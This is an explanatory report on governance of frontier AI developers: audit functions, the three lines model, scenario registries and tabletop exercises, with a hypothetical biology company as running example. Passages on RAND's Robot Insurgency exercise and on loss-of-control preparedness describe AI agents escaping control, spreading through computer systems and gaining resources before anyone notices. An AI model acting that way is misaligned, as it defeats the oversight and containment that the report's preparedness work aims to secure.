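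Some remedies make it safer for employees to speak up. When Leveson and Thomas interview people about problems in an organisation, they promise anonymity and let interviewees steer the conversation. They also want companies to analyse safety without assigning blame. Scenario writers can do the same by referring to roles instead of people and asking what would make a sensible person in that role ignore a warning. After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI's board announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which could help a warning get past middle management but would help less with a board that acts before it has made a full inquiry.

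The legal risk is harder to remove. Having lawyers direct the exercise may keep the records confidential in some countries, but it may also make it harder for the company to share the results with the staff who need them. To keep sensitive security details from attackers, Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures on how well their controls work and give the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. The same arrangement could suit governance scenarios, although a court order might override the promise of confidentiality.

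The record may even help a company in court if it shows that managers identified a weakness, assigned someone to fix it and confirmed that the work was done. The most damaging record is probably one showing that the company knew about a weakness and didn't fix it, so a company that writes these scenarios should be ready to act on them.

None of these measures will help much if the wrong person runs the exercise. A reviewer who has seen a manager suppress her warnings is unlikely to describe it, even anonymously, if that manager will read the answers.

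## Who should run the analysis

A reviewer in that position would be safer talking to someone outside her manager's department. But an outsider may not understand how the filter works and may have no power to fix the problem she describes. Whoever runs a scenario exercise or a reverse stress test needs to know the company well, be independent of the people whose failures might come up, and be able to get something changed. Each of the obvious candidates falls short somewhere:

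| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that build the models | Know the model and its safeguards best | Low, because the analysis might delay their own launch | Can fix technical faults, but not the pressure from above |
| Central risk team under a chief risk officer | Sees across departments, but relies on what they report | Separate from the product teams, but still part of management | Depends on whether the officer can stop a launch |
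| Internal audit | Knows the company's procedures, but often little about AI | Reports to the board | Can report a failure, but can't order a change |
| Board committee | Works part-time and relies on executives | Depends on the directors' ties to management | Can block a release or replace the chief executive |
| Outside consultants or auditors | Know other companies, but see only what this one shows them | Depends on who pays them | Can only advise, unless a law or contract says otherwise |
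| Public authority | Can compare companies, but knows each one least | Gains nothing from a launch, though companies may lobby it | Depends on the law |

The board has the most power and can stop almost anything, but the engineers know the most about what needs to be stopped. Assigning the analysis to a single group doesn't solve this problem, so most proposals divide the work.

### The three lines model at an AI company

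*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could divide risk management using the three lines of defense model. Schuett thinks the first explicit mention of the model was probably in 2003, either in a paper by Roman Kräussl or in a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority.

In the first line, research leads are responsible for risk on their own projects, middle managers sit above them, and an executive such as the chief technology officer has overall responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting the executive's role between several people because nobody may then feel fully responsible. He lists scenario planning and wargaming among the methods the first line could use, so the people who build the models would also imagine how things could go wrong.

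The second line consists of a central risk team and the company's legal and compliance staff. They oversee the first line and give it methods and specialist advice. A chief risk officer is responsible for the whole process. Lawyers who can make decisions, rather than only advise, are part of the first line.

Schuett thinks companies arguably should not give second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, whose members rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Many AI developers would struggle to follow this advice because their safety researchers may be the only people outside the product teams who understand the models well enough to challenge a scenario.

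Schuett suggests that internal auditors, the third line, could hire a red team to see whether the first two lines have missed any important risks. They could also look for ways staff might get around a policy, and check how well the company has implemented the three lines model.

Schuett recounts four weaknesses that Arndorfer and Minto identified in the model. People in the first line often gain more from taking risks than from reducing them. The second line is often too close to them or lacks the skill to challenge them. Internal audit depends on the knowledge of individual auditors. Davies and Zhivitskaya sum up another common complaint, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Other critics point out that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. At the biology company, the risk team could challenge every scenario it received and never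 learn that a launch manager had removed one.

Despite this, the model is popular. When Huibers surveyed 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries in 2015, 75% reported that their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk, and he describes his own arguments for it as theoretical. He gives little weight to the scandals it failed to prevent, since the companies involved may have applied it badly, or to its popularity, since companies may simply have stuck with what they had.

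### The case for internal audit

Schuett made a fuller case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Directors depend on executives for information, and executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. At the biology company, the risk officer might report that monitoring fails 10% of the time, and the head of audit might add that nobody has measured that rate during a launch week.

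Auditors could also check whether a developer follows its frontier safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would cost so much that the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the measures are adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company is treating compliance as a formality.

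He would also make internal audit a contact point for whistleblowers, which is not one of its usual roles. The reviewer whose manager suppressed her warnings could go to the auditors, who could take the matter to the board without sensitive information leaving the company.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He also notes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence nominally independent auditors, and that few people know both auditing and frontier AI. He finds it difficult to tell what, if anything, an internal audit function would have changed in OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023.

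Internal audit has more evidence behind it than the three lines model as a whole, but little of that evidence concerns catastrophes. Carcello and colleagues, whom Schuett cites, surveyed 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. This shows that audits reassured managers, or perhaps that they reduced risk, but a manager's perception is a poor measure of how likely a rare disaster is.

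Schuett left open how a developer would set up such a function, which Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance. They judge that model audits cost the most and go out of date fastest, while governance audits cost the least, delay releases the least and stay accurate the longest, because a company's escalation rules change less often than its models.

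An auditor checking whether a safety officer can really stop a launch needs to understand authority and incentives more than neural networks, which helps with the shortage of suitable auditors. For the technical parts, Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, where an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and controls how much sensitive information each of them sees.

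They also discuss how often to audit, citing figures that show developers release major models roughly every 110 days. An auditor who came once a year would therefore arrive after about three releases. An annual audit may be enough for the board's rules, but a company that changed its launch procedure between audits would need a quicker check. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks at frontier developers cover governance.

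### Dividing the work of a reverse stress test

The three lines model suggests a simple division for a reverse stress test. The first line writes the scenarios, the second challenges them, and the third checks that the company did the work and acted on it. With a board committee added, the biology company could assign the tasks like this:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choose the failure and set the acceptable level of risk | Board committee |
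| List the barriers and describe how each could fail | Engineers, reviewers, support staff and the duty manager |
| Combine the causes, look for shared ones and challenge the answers | Central risk team |
| Decide what to change | Chief executive, with the board committee's approval |
| Check that the exercise took place and the changes work | Internal audit |

The board committee starts the analysis by choosing which failures to examine, because managers who want a launch shouldn't make that choice. The staff who operate the barriers have to take part because only they can see some of the causes. For example, only the duty manager knows how reluctant he would be to turn off a feature in launch week. The risk team is the first to see all the answers together, so it is the most likely to notice that they all involve a launch.

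Staff might still write about the filter but avoid writing about their managers. The risk team should therefore interview staff separately and write the governance scenarios itself. As a general rule, nobody would write the only scenario about their own failure, so an outside firm could write any scenario in which the risk team or the board fails.

Internal auditors should not help write the scenarios, because they would later have to judge their own work. They should also do more than confirm that a workshop took place. Suppose managers report that they have completed all 12 changes agreed after last year's exercise. The auditors test the changes and find that 7 exist only on paper, including the rule that the launch team can't overrule the duty manager. The board would probably learn more from that finding than from another set of scenarios.

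Somebody has to be accountable for the whole exercise, and the chief risk officer is the natural choice. A developer without an audit team could give the third-line duties to one person, as Schuett suggests for research labs. That person would need to report to the board and have no other job that depends on the launch.

### Existing bodies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

None of the three companies appeared to use this structure when Schuett revised his article on internal audit in 2024. Their arrangements at that time were quite different from one another:

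- **Anthropic.** The board had to approve changes to the company's safety framework. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could elect and remove some of the directors.
- **OpenAI.** A Preparedness team managed catastrophic risks from the company's models, and OpenAI had announced a Safety Advisory Group with members from several departments. The board could overrule senior management on certain decisions.
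- **Google DeepMind.** A Responsibility and Safety Council dealt mostly with whether the company upheld its ethical principles for AI.

Schuett found no public evidence that these developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function, though he noted that they might have such structures under other names. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, had an internal audit team, as he had reported in 2022. But audit teams at large technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society.

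These companies have updated their frameworks since then, so the duties of each body may have changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates developers' safety practices, still found that company frameworks sometimes lacked clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits. It credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

Oversight bodies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet could do much of the work if they have kept the roles they had in 2024. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could challenge scenarios from the product teams. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could commission the scenarios in which the board fails, because it has some power to replace directors. Alphabet could train some of its auditors in AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic would first have to create an audit function.

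### What experts supported in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what companies trying to build AGI should do. They invited 92 people and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and most of the others came from universities and civil society. Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answered "I don't know". Twenty statements were optional, so fewer people rated those.

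| Practice | Number who answered | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Same, leaving out "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 51 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Emergency response plan | 51 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Risk assessment before training | 51 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Outside audits of governance | 37 | 86.5% | 91.4% |
| Internal audit | 51 | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 90.9% |
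| Chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 88.2% |

The statement about emergency plans said that companies should practise carrying them out as well as have them, so the 96% supported exercises too.

The four governance structures are hard to rank by support. Among respondents with an opinion, a board risk committee had more support than internal audit. Internal audit seems more popular overall only because four people answered "I don't know" about the committee. Respondents were not asked to choose between the structures, and a company doesn't have to.

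The high percentages are also weaker evidence than they seem. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each of the 50 practices, so support for internal audit was typical for this survey. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, since a respondent could support a chief risk officer without saying whether the officer should be able to stop a launch. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or at most about 22 seconds per statement. The sample probably also overrepresented experts the researchers already knew, and the survey did not collect respondents' reasons.

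The figures show opinion from spring 2023, before the first frontier safety frameworks appeared. A newer survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), found similar support for assessing risk. Two of the three measures that stood out were risk assessments and outside audits of models, both done before deployment. Each had more than 60% agreement in all four areas of risk the survey covered. Experts' support for risk assessment therefore seems to have lasted, but it doesn't show who should do the assessing.

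### Outside auditors and four levels of assurance

Outsiders are the obvious people to check scenarios about the board, but today they mostly examine models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. With access to confidential material such as governance records and staff interviews, the auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

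Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller look at risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

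The levels matter for a reverse stress test because a company could fake one. The biology company might show its auditors a record of scenarios, challenges and changes that was all written the week before they arrived. An auditor who relies on the company's documents could easily accept that record, while one who also interviews the reviewers and checks the documents against old messages would be more likely to notice it was fake. But no auditor can yet guarantee that a determined company hasn't deceived them.

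Audit findings can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically if any of those assumptions fails. If an auditor had approved the biology company's review team on the assumption that it could read 2,000 requests a day, the approval would lapse when the price war cut that capacity to 1,200.

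Companies would usually pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body that oversees the auditors. They also suggest exploring other ways to pay for audits. Several of them work for organisations that already assess AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits, which is a reason to look for support from other sources. Even so, the concern about companies checking their own work is reasonable.

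### A public registry of plans

Even a perfectly audited company controls only part of the response to a disaster. Suppose somebody steals the biology company's model and runs it on rented computers. The company plans to ask the cloud provider to shut down the copy, the cloud provider plans to wait for a government order, and the government agency plans to issue an order once the company confirms that the copy is causing harm. The company can't confirm this because it has no access to the copy, so nobody acts, even though each plan seems reasonable by itself.

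Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a Scenario Response Registry to expose such problems in advance. It would work as follows:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members chooses a set of scenarios and specifies the possible harms.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file "if-then" plans for them. Each plan states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside.
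3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to new or revised scenarios.

The plans would follow a standard format so that the authority could compare them, and carry a date so that an organisation couldn't later claim to have planned something else. The scenarios could be widely available, but only the organisations involved and the authority would have access to the plans.

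Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Organisations could also post a bond, which they would lose if one of their triggers was met and they didn't act. The authority would update its scores over time and use them to decide how closely to audit each organisation. A company that wanted to protect its bond could choose a trigger so extreme that it would probably never be met, so the authority would have to give such plans lower scores.

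The proposal draws on nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, where organisations agree in advance on whom to notify and how. Mengesha also cites an experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which players had to invest together to avoid a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know where the danger point was. The experiment supports the registry only in part, because organisations would learn more about one another's plans but still not know how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous.

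Mengesha acknowledges many obstacles. Companies bear the cost of preparing while everyone shares the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. They also prefer vague plans, because a clear trigger limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. A trigger can also be so sensitive that it causes false alarms, or so lax that it lets harm build up. Rival countries are unlikely to share their weaknesses, and companies or officials could skew the choice of scenarios in their own favor.

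For these reasons, Mengesha doesn't expect a global registry soon and suggests starting within one country, between two allies or among a few companies. The smallest useful version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review their plans and regular tabletop exercises. Mengesha also foresees that organisations may file detailed plans they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out, a problem the exercises would help with.

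## Tabletop exercises and crisis simulations

In an exercise, people respond to an invented crisis so that the organisation can find problems in its plan before a real one. A plan that looks complete can still fail. For example, it may name an engineer who has since left, or depend on a switch that nobody has ever used.

### How organisers build an exercise

Organisers start with an objective, which should be narrow enough to make clear what to look for and who should take part. For example, an exercise might test whether someone can withdraw the model within an hour on a Saturday night, rather than general readiness for an emergency. The participants would then be the duty manager who works on Saturdays, the engineers who would get the call, and the executives whose permission they would need.

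The organisers then write an opening situation and a series of injects, which are prepared messages that introduce new information during the exercise. An inject might be a test result, an email from a customer or a call from a journalist. It should force participants to make a decision or doubt one they have already made. The injects should also leave out some information, because people in a real crisis have to act before they know what has happened.

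RAND, an American research organisation, has used a simple version of this design dozens of times. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions for 10 to 16 people, in which a crisis unfolds over two turns. In the sessions it reports on, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The participants discussed what the crisis meant, compared possible responses and recommended one to the president. They then received an update set about a week later and advised the president again. Nobody has to prepare, so RAND can give the same scenario to many different groups.

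RAND also assigns notetakers, and a company should do the same. The notes should show who decided what, when, on what information and with what authority. Without them, participants end up arguing in the review about what they remember. They should use the review to go through the notes, agree on changes, and give each change an owner and a deadline.

Organisers also have to resist helping participants. If nobody in the room can find the emergency number for the company's cloud provider, organisers should let them keep looking, because the missing number is a finding.

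### From discussion to live drill

A functional test falls between a tabletop exercise and a live drill. Staff carry out the response, but on a copy of the system that no customers use. Suppose the biology company wants to know whether it can withdraw its model:

| | What staff do | What the company might discover | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Managers explain who would withdraw the model and how | The duty manager and the safety officer each think the other has the authority | Whether the switch works |
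| Functional test | The duty manager gets permission at 3 a.m. and withdraws the copy | His password has expired, and a five-minute job takes 50 minutes | Whether customers could cope |
| Live drill | Staff withdraw the real model for an hour | A partner's product keeps answering questions from an old version | How staff would act if they thought the danger was real |

*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský et al., 2026) describes tabletop exercises as much lighter than technical exercises on simulated networks, and also useful for less technical staff. They are therefore a sensible place to start. But a company that runs only tabletop exercises will learn only what its managers believe. A manager can say "I would turn it off" without testing how long that would take.

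A live drill can itself cause harm, because hospital laboratories depend on the biology features. The company could start with customers who have agreed to take part, or withdraw an old version that few people still use.

Managers will also withdraw a model more readily in an exercise than in a real incident, because they lose no sales by doing so. The company can partly correct for this by holding the tabletop exercise in launch week, when the duty manager is actually reluctant to turn off a feature. If the launch team says it is too busy to attend, it may also be too busy to respond to a real incident that week.

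### An exercise in four stages

A two-hour exercise for the biology company could begin at 7 p.m. on a Friday in the scenario. The company updated its filter on Tuesday, and the number of requests flagged as doubtful has since halved. Nobody knows whether customers are asking fewer dangerous questions or the filter is missing more of them. The participants are the duty manager, the safety officer, an engineer, a lawyer, the head of customer support and the chief executive. The organisers keep the chief executive out of the room for the first half hour to simulate being on a flight.

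| Imaginary time | New information | Decision | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 7 p.m. | A tester sends ten dangerous requests, and the filter lets six through. The fault may affect every subject, including biology | Who may withdraw the model? | Someone with the authority gives the order before the chief executive lands |
| Friday, 10 p.m. | Since Tuesday, an account at a university laboratory has received detailed answers about a pathogen | Whom should the company notify? | The first warning goes out that night and separates what the company knows from what it suspects |
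| Saturday, 9 a.m. | Three hospital laboratories can't work without the model, and a journalist asks whether it helped somebody make a weapon | What should the company tell customers? | The hospitals get advice they can use, and the company doesn't have to take anything back later |
| Sunday, 5 p.m. | Engineers have repaired the filter, which blocks all 50 of their test requests. The largest customer will leave unless the model returns by Monday | When should the model return? | Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the contract decides, using a test that the company chose in advance |

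The first decision is awkward because the duty manager can turn off the biology features, but only the chief executive can withdraw the whole model. If the participants decide to wait for the chief executive's plane to land, the company needs to name a deputy.

On Friday night, nobody can tell whether the laboratory had a good reason for its questions or someone had stolen its password. The lawyer will probably want to wait until the company finds out which it was. The organisers should watch whether anyone knows which authority to call and who is allowed to hand over a customer's records, and whether that authority answers at 10 p.m.

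On Saturday, the organisers can add that the police have asked the company not to mention the laboratory. The participants should write the message to customers instead of describing it. They may be tempted to assure customers that nobody has been harmed, without knowing whether that is true.

The engineers' result is weaker evidence for resuming than it looks, because a filter that missed 5% of dangerous requests would still have about an 8% chance of blocking all 50 in the test. If they sent 300 requests and the filter blocked every one, even a miss rate of 1% would be unlikely, because a filter with that miss rate would block all 300 only about 5% of the time. This holds only if the test requests resemble the ones that customers send. Participants who are thinking about the contract may not do this calculation, so the company should do it before the exercise and write the answer into its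 plan.

The company can later repeat the exercise with one detail changed. For example, participants who immediately called the authorities when the account belonged to a university may find reasons to wait when it belongs to the company's largest customer.

### Exercises with companies and governments

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held what it described as the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The exercise took place on 13 June 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the National Security Agency took part.

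CISA planned a second exercise for later that year, with companies that build AI into critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency has held both exercises to find out how companies and government could share information and work together. It planned to use the lessons in a playbook on coordinating the response to AI security incidents.

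Part of the early work was agreeing on terms, which a CISA official described to the news site CyberScoop as "establishing the lexicon" with companies that were new to the field. The public account of the first exercise gives little detail about what went wrong. CISA's press release includes supportive statements from ten companies but no findings about failures. It shows that developers and agencies were willing to practise together, which is some progress, but not whether any of them could withdraw a model.

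Intelligence Rising is a much longer-range game. Players play governments, including China's, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form scenario exercise and became a more structured tabletop exercise in 2019. Its three lead facilitators, questioned by an independent party, have drawn lessons from the games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The game suits questions about how rivalry between companies and countries might develop over a decade, but a developer that wants to test its out-of-hours procedures needs a narrower exercise.

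RAND's series is the largest of the three. Girven, a RAND researcher, counts 52 sessions on nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders contributing more than 1,400 hours of play. That averages 13 or 14 people per session.

Smith and colleagues ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times. Participants first face a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second turn, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control caused it and are spreading through computer systems around the world. Participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they prioritised finding out quickly who was responsible. Many also wanted to be able to analyse AI models at short notice, and pointed out that most people who could do this work in the private sector. A developer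 that could show within hours whether its model was involved in an attack would provide much of what these participants lacked.

Many participants also thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be almost impossible. That finding depends heavily on the scenario, in which the agents had spread everywhere before the participants learned what they were. Their request for an advance plan is more convincing, because they wanted one regardless of who had caused the attack.

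In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants' recommendations in another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, depended on how long they thought the government had to react to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first country to have AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal processes. A company could test its own managers for this tendency with an inject announcing a deadline that turns out to be only a rumour. The notes would show whether anyone checked the deadline before skipping a safety review to meet it.

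The most recent exercises put European officials in a similar position. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model for anyone to download, with few safety constraints, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

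The officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They had no trustworthy way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. They also found it hard to act against a company their government had publicly funded, since that meant admitting their own failure.

If the biology company told officials on Friday night only that its filter "may have experienced degraded performance", they would be as helpless as the officials in these exercises. The company could instead send the failed tests, the number of accounts affected, and the name of someone who can answer questions all weekend.

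These exercises show what informed participants found missing when they imagined a crisis, but they don't show how well a government or company would handle a real one. American and European participants both wanted plans agreed in advance and an independent way to assess models. Because RAND's methods shaped both sets of exercises, this agreement is weaker evidence than if separate organisers had found it.

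### What emergency planners ask for

Exercises need a point at which the emergency begins, but planners have found none that developers agree on. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined cases in which people fail to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, and found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want developers to write well-defined escalation rules, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

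They also warn that containment may not work if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. An exercise about loss of control should therefore start with an ambiguous sign, such as an unexplained bill for computing power, rather than with proof, because the most important decision comes while the participants can still argue that nothing is wrong.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked the US government to hold regular drills and revise its plans to address the weaknesses the drills exposed. In their loss-of-control scenario, some of the developer's employees believe a new system threatens national security, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Organisers can recreate this in an exercise by privately giving one junior participant a worrying fact and watching whether it reaches the person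 in charge.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on preventing emergencies than on responding to them. It starts from the four phases of China's emergency system: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. It recommends that China require developers to maintain frontier safety frameworks, which would serve the first two phases.

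A company that is proud of how fast it can withdraw a model may feel freer to release a dangerous one, and withdrawal can't take back an answer that a customer has already read. But a tabletop exercise can test prevention as easily as withdrawal, because prevention also depends on people making decisions, such as calling off a launch after a bad evaluation.

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked ways to improve AI security. They put incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but left them out of the ten most important areas, which suggests that experts see response planning as a cheap improvement rather than a decisive one. The ranking isn't wholly independent, because employees of Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, helped design the method.

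Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, offer a more systematic way to choose. Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact and prepare for those ranked highest. Mengesha and colleagues think this works poorly for AI, because nobody can estimate the likelihoods well and a plan made for one scenario rarely fits another. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that, like COVID-19, spreads before people have symptoms.

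Their alternative asks what a government must be able to do in many different crises. It has three steps:

1. **Build a library of scenarios.** The library covers four types of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each type, the researchers choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. This guards against a lopsided list. When the United States drew up 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of them were about terrorism.
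2. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Assessors judge whether the capability is relevant, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others.
3. **Apply a decision rule.** A cautious government might choose capabilities that help in most scenarios and rarely backfire. Another might care only about what it could not do without in the very worst ones.

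Mengesha and colleagues have so far rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and regard the results as illustrative. Assessors thought that a government would need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. The ability to bring institutions together quickly helped across many scenarios but was decisive in only 4% of them. The ability to contain a model already in use was decisive in 32%, more than any other capability.

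The method is for governments, but a developer could apply it on a single sheet of paper. The biology company might list four crises: a customer seeks help with a pathogen, somebody steals the model, a filter update fails, and the board dismisses the chief executive in launch week. All four require the company to reach someone with authority at any hour, so it should practise that first. Only the theft requires a cloud provider to shut down a stolen copy, but nothing else will work in that case, and the company would neglect to prepare for it if it only counted how many crises call for each response.

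Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method sets no triggers, so a government can't use it to decide when to act. An organisation needs escalation rules for that, and it can test them against past events.

### Replaying past incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten documented incidents. The rules have eight criteria: whether AI was a cause, whether the subject falls outside the rules, whether an automatic trigger applies, whether similar incidents came before, how bad the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, whether it is permanent, and whether the incident was a near miss. The automatic triggers are help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work),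 and the developer's loss of control.

For each incident, the researchers asked whether the rules would have led to escalation, which criterion would have caused it, and what evidence people would have had at different times. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected or whether the developer's data was available, to see when the result changed. Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to no international response.

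The rules worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code. They worked less well on harm that builds up. At the peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Any single image might have seemed too minor to escalate, and the rules caught the problem only because one criterion groups related incidents together. Even when grouped, the images did not reach the required severity in any one category of harm on the published scale, so the result depended on how the researchers judged the total harm.

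The incidents that led to no response are the most useful to a developer. The rules discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, although confirmed help from a model would have triggered escalation at once. In another incident, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The rules discarded this one because AI had not caused the attack. That may be reasonable for an international body, but a developer with the same rule would ignore the kind of warning that only it can see.

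Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four features of current rules, and each could appear in a company's own procedures:

- **The rule waits for proof of harm.** A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what happened next.
- **The rule looks at one incident at a time.** Reviewers close a hundred small cases without noticing that they have the same cause.
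- **Nobody can measure the threshold.** "Serious harm to health" means little to an engineer looking at a log.
- **The rule expects an event with a beginning and an end.** OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That goes on every week, so a rule that reacts to harm would either always be on or never come on.

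For ongoing harm, they suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer would measure the usual rate of harm and escalate when it rises abnormally. This requires an agreed definition of the harm and continuous measurement. Gomez and colleagues find that AI companies have so far published only occasional snapshots, using different definitions.

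The study is small, and the same team wrote the rules, chose the incidents and judged the results. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have decided differently, and want the rules tested in tabletop exercises with a wider range of people. Still, a few people with a list of old incidents could run a replay in an afternoon.

Replaying a past incident can also show where a good outcome depended on luck. Suppose the biology company once stopped a dangerous customer within two hours because the reviewer who spotted him happened to know the safety officer. The company would have recorded that as a success. In a replay, the organisers assume that the reviewer is on holiday and ask what her replacement would have done. If he would have filed a form that the safety officer reads only on Mondays, the company has found a weakness in its process, even though it handled the original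 incident well.

### What predicts success, and when exercises become ritual

There is little evidence on whether exercises lead to better decisions in real crises. Borchers and colleagues studied the narrower question of what predicts success within an exercise. They analysed 23 teams, with 76 members in total, mostly students, in five cybersecurity exercises in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Each exercise lasted about 90 minutes and included up to 18 tasks, such as blocking a suspicious connection or deciding whether to inform a national authority.

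The researchers graded both the thinking each task required and the thinking shown in the team's emails on a six-level scale, from remembering a fact to creating something new. Teams were less likely to complete a task when the two levels differed. Each step of mismatch, up to two, multiplied the odds of success by 0.65. A team with a 70% chance of completing a task would have about a 60% chance with one step of mismatch and about a 50% chance with two.

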